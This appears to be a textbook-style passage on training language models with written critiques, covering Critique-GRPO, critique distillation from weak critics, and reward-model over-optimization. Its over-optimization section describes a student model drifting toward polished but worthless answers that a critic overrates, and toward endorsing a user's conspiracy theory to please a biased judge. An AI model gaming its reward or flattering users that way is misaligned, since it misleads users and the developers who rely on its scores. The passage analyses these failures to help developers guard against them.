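Critique-GRPO, first released in June 2025, adds critiques to reinforcement learning. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback*, developed it after ordinary reinforcement learning failed to improve Qwen2.5-7B beyond about 120 training steps. Training on eight times as many problems didn't help. The best version still failed all four attempts at 29% of its training problems. As in CTRL's training, the model learns nothing from a group of answers that all fail.

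The researchers then had the model revise its failed answers with three kinds of feedback.

| Feedback | Revisions that were right | Problems solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| "Incorrect" | 2.1% | 7.1% |
| "Incorrect", with the right answer | 2.0% | 6.9% |
| Step-by-step critique from GPT-4o | 36.5% | 55.4% |

GPT-4o had the right answer when it wrote its critiques, and the paper's example critique reveals that answer. But the right answer alone was no more useful than a bare verdict of right or wrong, so most of the critiques' advantage must have come from their explanations.

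Critique-GRPO uses these revisions in training. The student writes seven answers to a problem. If all seven are wrong, it revises them with critiques, and one revision joins the group, preferably a right one. Training then reinforces right answers as usual, but gives extra weight to words in the revision that the student would have been unlikely to write. If the student gives a word probability $p$, its weight is

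$$\frac{\gamma p}{(p+\gamma)^2},\qquad \gamma=0.1.$$

The weight peaks at 0.25 when $p$ is 10% and falls to about 0.08 for words the student was already sure of.

The next table gives average accuracy on eight tests of mathematics, science and general reasoning. The row without critiques is the closest baseline because its method includes the same changes to the basic algorithm.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B |
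|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0 | 53.2 |
| Imitating expert solutions | 33.0 | 56.3 |
| Reinforcement learning without critiques | 42.7 | 64.5 |
| With "incorrect" as the critique | 44.6 | 66.0 |
| With "incorrect" and the right answer | 45.3 | 66.3 |
| With step-by-step critiques | 47.1 | 68.3 |

Imitation barely helped in this study, even though the model was imitating solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model. Sharma and colleagues had found imitation hard to beat, but they tested how well models follow everyday instructions and compared imitation with training on a critic's preferences. This study compared it with training on a reward for correct answers. Sharma and colleagues' finding therefore doesn't extend to every task or every kind of feedback.

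The verdict alone accounted for more than 40% of the benefit of critiques. How training uses the revisions also matters a great deal. In a test on Qwen2.5-7B that added one part of the method at a time, using a randomly chosen revision raised accuracy by only 0.6 points, preferring correct revisions added 0.7, and giving extra weight to unlikely words added 3.1.

The choice of critic made surprisingly little difference. Qwen2.5-7B reached 46.8% with critiques from Llama 3.1 405B, 47.1% with GPT-4o, and 48.0% with a 7-billion-parameter model trained as a critic. Qwen3-8B did almost as well when it criticised itself with the right answers in view (68.1%) as it did with GPT-4o. Without the right answers, its self-critiques led to 66.1%. Access to the right answers was therefore worth about two points, while replacing the model itself with GPT-4o as critic was worth almost nothing. (Some of the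 tests have only 30 or 40 problems, so differences of a point mean little.)

Zhang and colleagues also tested a weaker teacher. Qwen3-8B reached 65.6% when it learned from revisions written by its less capable base version, compared with 63.8% for standard reinforcement learning and 64.5% for the closer baseline. It reached 66.3% when it wrote the revisions itself from the same kind of critique. This shows that a student can benefit from a weaker model's work, but the experiment didn't test a weak critic, because the weaker model wrote the revisions and the critiques contained the right answers.

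Whether critiques help depends on what they say. When the researchers swapped "correct" and "incorrect" in the critiques, training became unstable and accuracy fell. Tripling the length of the critiques also lowered Qwen2.5-7B's average from 47.1% to 46.0%.

The paper argues that an accurate diagnosis should speed up learning. Suppose a solution has $L$ steps, each with $S$ options, of which one is right. A student that learns only whether the whole solution is right may have to search through $S^L$ possibilities. If a critic always locates the first wrong step, the student can fix one step at a time, in about $L\times S$ attempts. If the critic also supplies the right step, the student needs only about $L$ attempts. With ten steps and five options, these numbers are roughly 9.8 million, 50 and 10. The argument assumes a critic that makes no mistakes. A critic that is right 90% of the time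 at each step would judge all ten steps correctly only 35% of the time.

### Teaching a strong model to anticipate a weak critic

Jin and colleagues, whose weak critics improved stronger models at test time, also tested whether the benefit could outlast the critic. Their method, on-policy critique distillation, trains the strong model to answer as if it had already read the critique. Each epoch goes as follows:

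1. The strong model writes eight answers to each question.
2. The weak model criticises each answer.
3. The strong model revises each answer using its critique.
4. A filter keeps a critique only if the revised answer is correct and the critique is relevant and useful.
5. Training makes the strong model without the critique behave more like the same model with the critique.

For the last step, the researchers take the original answer and compare the two versions' predictions at every token. If $x$ is the question, $f$ the critique and $y_{<t}$ the answer up to token $t$, training minimises

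$$\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\Big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\Big\|\,\pi_{\text{frozen}}(\cdot\mid x,f,y_{<t})\Big),$$

where KL measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. Take the earlier problem about the coat. Just before the mistake in step 2, the model might give an 80% chance to taking 20% of £80. With the comment "Check what the 20% refers to", that chance might drop to 30%. Training moves the model without the comment towards the lower figure. The weak critic never has to know the original price, because the better prediction comes from the strong model itself.

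On instruction following (IFEval), a 3.8-billion-parameter critic gave feedback to the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4. Phi-4's accuracy without critiques rose from 61.60% to 68.09% after eight training steps, fell to 64.83% after 14, reached 68.74% after 24, and was 68.69% at the last measurement. In the test-time experiment, a live critic had raised accuracy to about 72%, so training kept about two thirds of that gain.

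The result on science questions (GPQA) is much weaker. With feedback from a 1.7-billion-parameter critic, a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 38.22% to 42.67% at epoch 5, then fell to 39.26% by epoch 9. The test had only 121 questions, so chance could account for much of the change between epochs. Reporting the best of ten epochs also makes the gain look larger than it probably is. Jin and colleagues suggest that weak critiques are less reliable on scientific problems, which require several precise steps.

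In both cases, supervision comes from correct answers as well as the weak critic, because the filter uses those answers to decide which critiques to keep. The paper doesn't compare the method with training on the same correct answers without a critic, so it can't show how much of the gain came from the critiques. If the first answer was already right and the revision stays right, a critique can also pass the correctness check without having helped, and only the relevance check can remove it.

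### Training too hard against a fixed critic

All three methods check the student's answers against a key. For essays and other work without a key, developers may have to use the critic's score as the reward. Training then reinforces anything the critic scores highly, including answers it overrates. *Over-optimization* happens when the critic's scores keep rising while real quality falls.

In a variant of the earlier example, the student's answers are still mostly poor or fair (29.8% are fair), but 0.1% are excellent and another 0.1% are worthless yet so polished that the critic gives them 1.2, more than it gives an excellent answer. The formula for preference training gives the following results.

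| $\beta$ | Polished but worthless answers | Critic's average score | True average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.1% | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 0.2 | 8% | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 0.1 | 71% | 1.04 | 0.19 |
| 0.05 | 98% | 1.20 | 0.02 |

A student model improves when trained moderately on a critic's feedback, but training it too hard ruins it. Yet the critic would have scored almost perfectly on an ordinary accuracy test, since it misjudged only one in a thousand of the student's original answers.

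Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgement and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. When they optimised a language model against one of the smaller models, the large model's score first rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the curve followed

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\ln d),$$

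where $d$ is the square root of the KL distance between the trained model and the original, and $a$ and $b$ are constants for a given reward model. The score peaks at $d=e^{a/b-1}$. With $a=1$ and $b=0.5$, the peak is 1.36, at a distance of 2.7. Lowering $b$ to 0.4 raises the peak to 1.79 and moves it out to 4.5. Larger reward models and those trained on more data had higher peaks, so a better critic allows more useful training before quality falls.

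Using a modern language model as the judge doesn't remove the problem. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) stresses that a judge's bias depends on the input, so unlike random noise, it doesn't cancel out with more training. For example, if the judge scores agreeable answers higher, the student may learn to endorse a user's conspiracy theory. An AI judge's consistency is usually an advantage over human raters, but here it makes the problem worse. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) points out that a judge with flawed principles passes on those flaws consistently and efficiently.

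Many developers now give the judge a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how rubrics extend reinforcement learning to tasks without checkable answers. A rubric narrows the judge's task, but the judge must still decide whether the answer meets each criterion, and it can get this wrong. In the essay experiment by Pan and colleagues, GPT-3.5 had a rubric and still gave later drafts inflated scores. The experiment involved no training, so it doesn't show how much a student would learn to exploit such errors.

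*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* warns that a student trained on written critiques and revisions may learn to follow every critique, including wrong ones. *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also warns that training may reinforce biases in a model's judgements or critiques. Retraining the critic alongside the student, as in ECHO, is a safer remedy when the critic also learns from an outside source of truth.

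### When a student can exceed its critic

A student model can surpass its critic if the critic helps it use knowledge it already has. This is the most likely explanation for the gains on IFEval, where Phi-4 could already follow most of the instructions it had missed.

The student can also do better than its critic if something removes the critic's mistakes. An answer key does this by keeping wrong revisions out of the training data. Random mistakes can also average out over many comparisons. Suppose a critic picks the better of two answers 60% of the time, with independent errors. Over 101 comparisons that involve the same lesson, the majority will be right about 98% of the time, so the student can learn the lesson far more reliably than the critic can judge any one pair.

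Suppose instead that the critic is always right on 60% of topics and always wrong on the other 40%. Its accuracy is the same, but more comparisons only reinforce the student's errors on that 40%. Strong knowledge of its own might protect the student, but training works against that knowledge. The critic's feedback can't correct the errors, so the correction has to come from an outside check, such as tests, an answer key or human ratings. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, notes that many systems keep some human supervision for this reason.

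Even a perfect critic helps only if its feedback leads the student model to a better answer. About 45% of the problems that Qwen2.5-7B kept failing stayed unsolved even with detailed critiques.

Training moves the student towards whatever the critic overrates, so a critic that was accurate on the student's early answers may be badly wrong about its later ones. Developers therefore need to know what kind of mistakes a critic makes as well as how many, and to check the trained student's answers for those mistakes.
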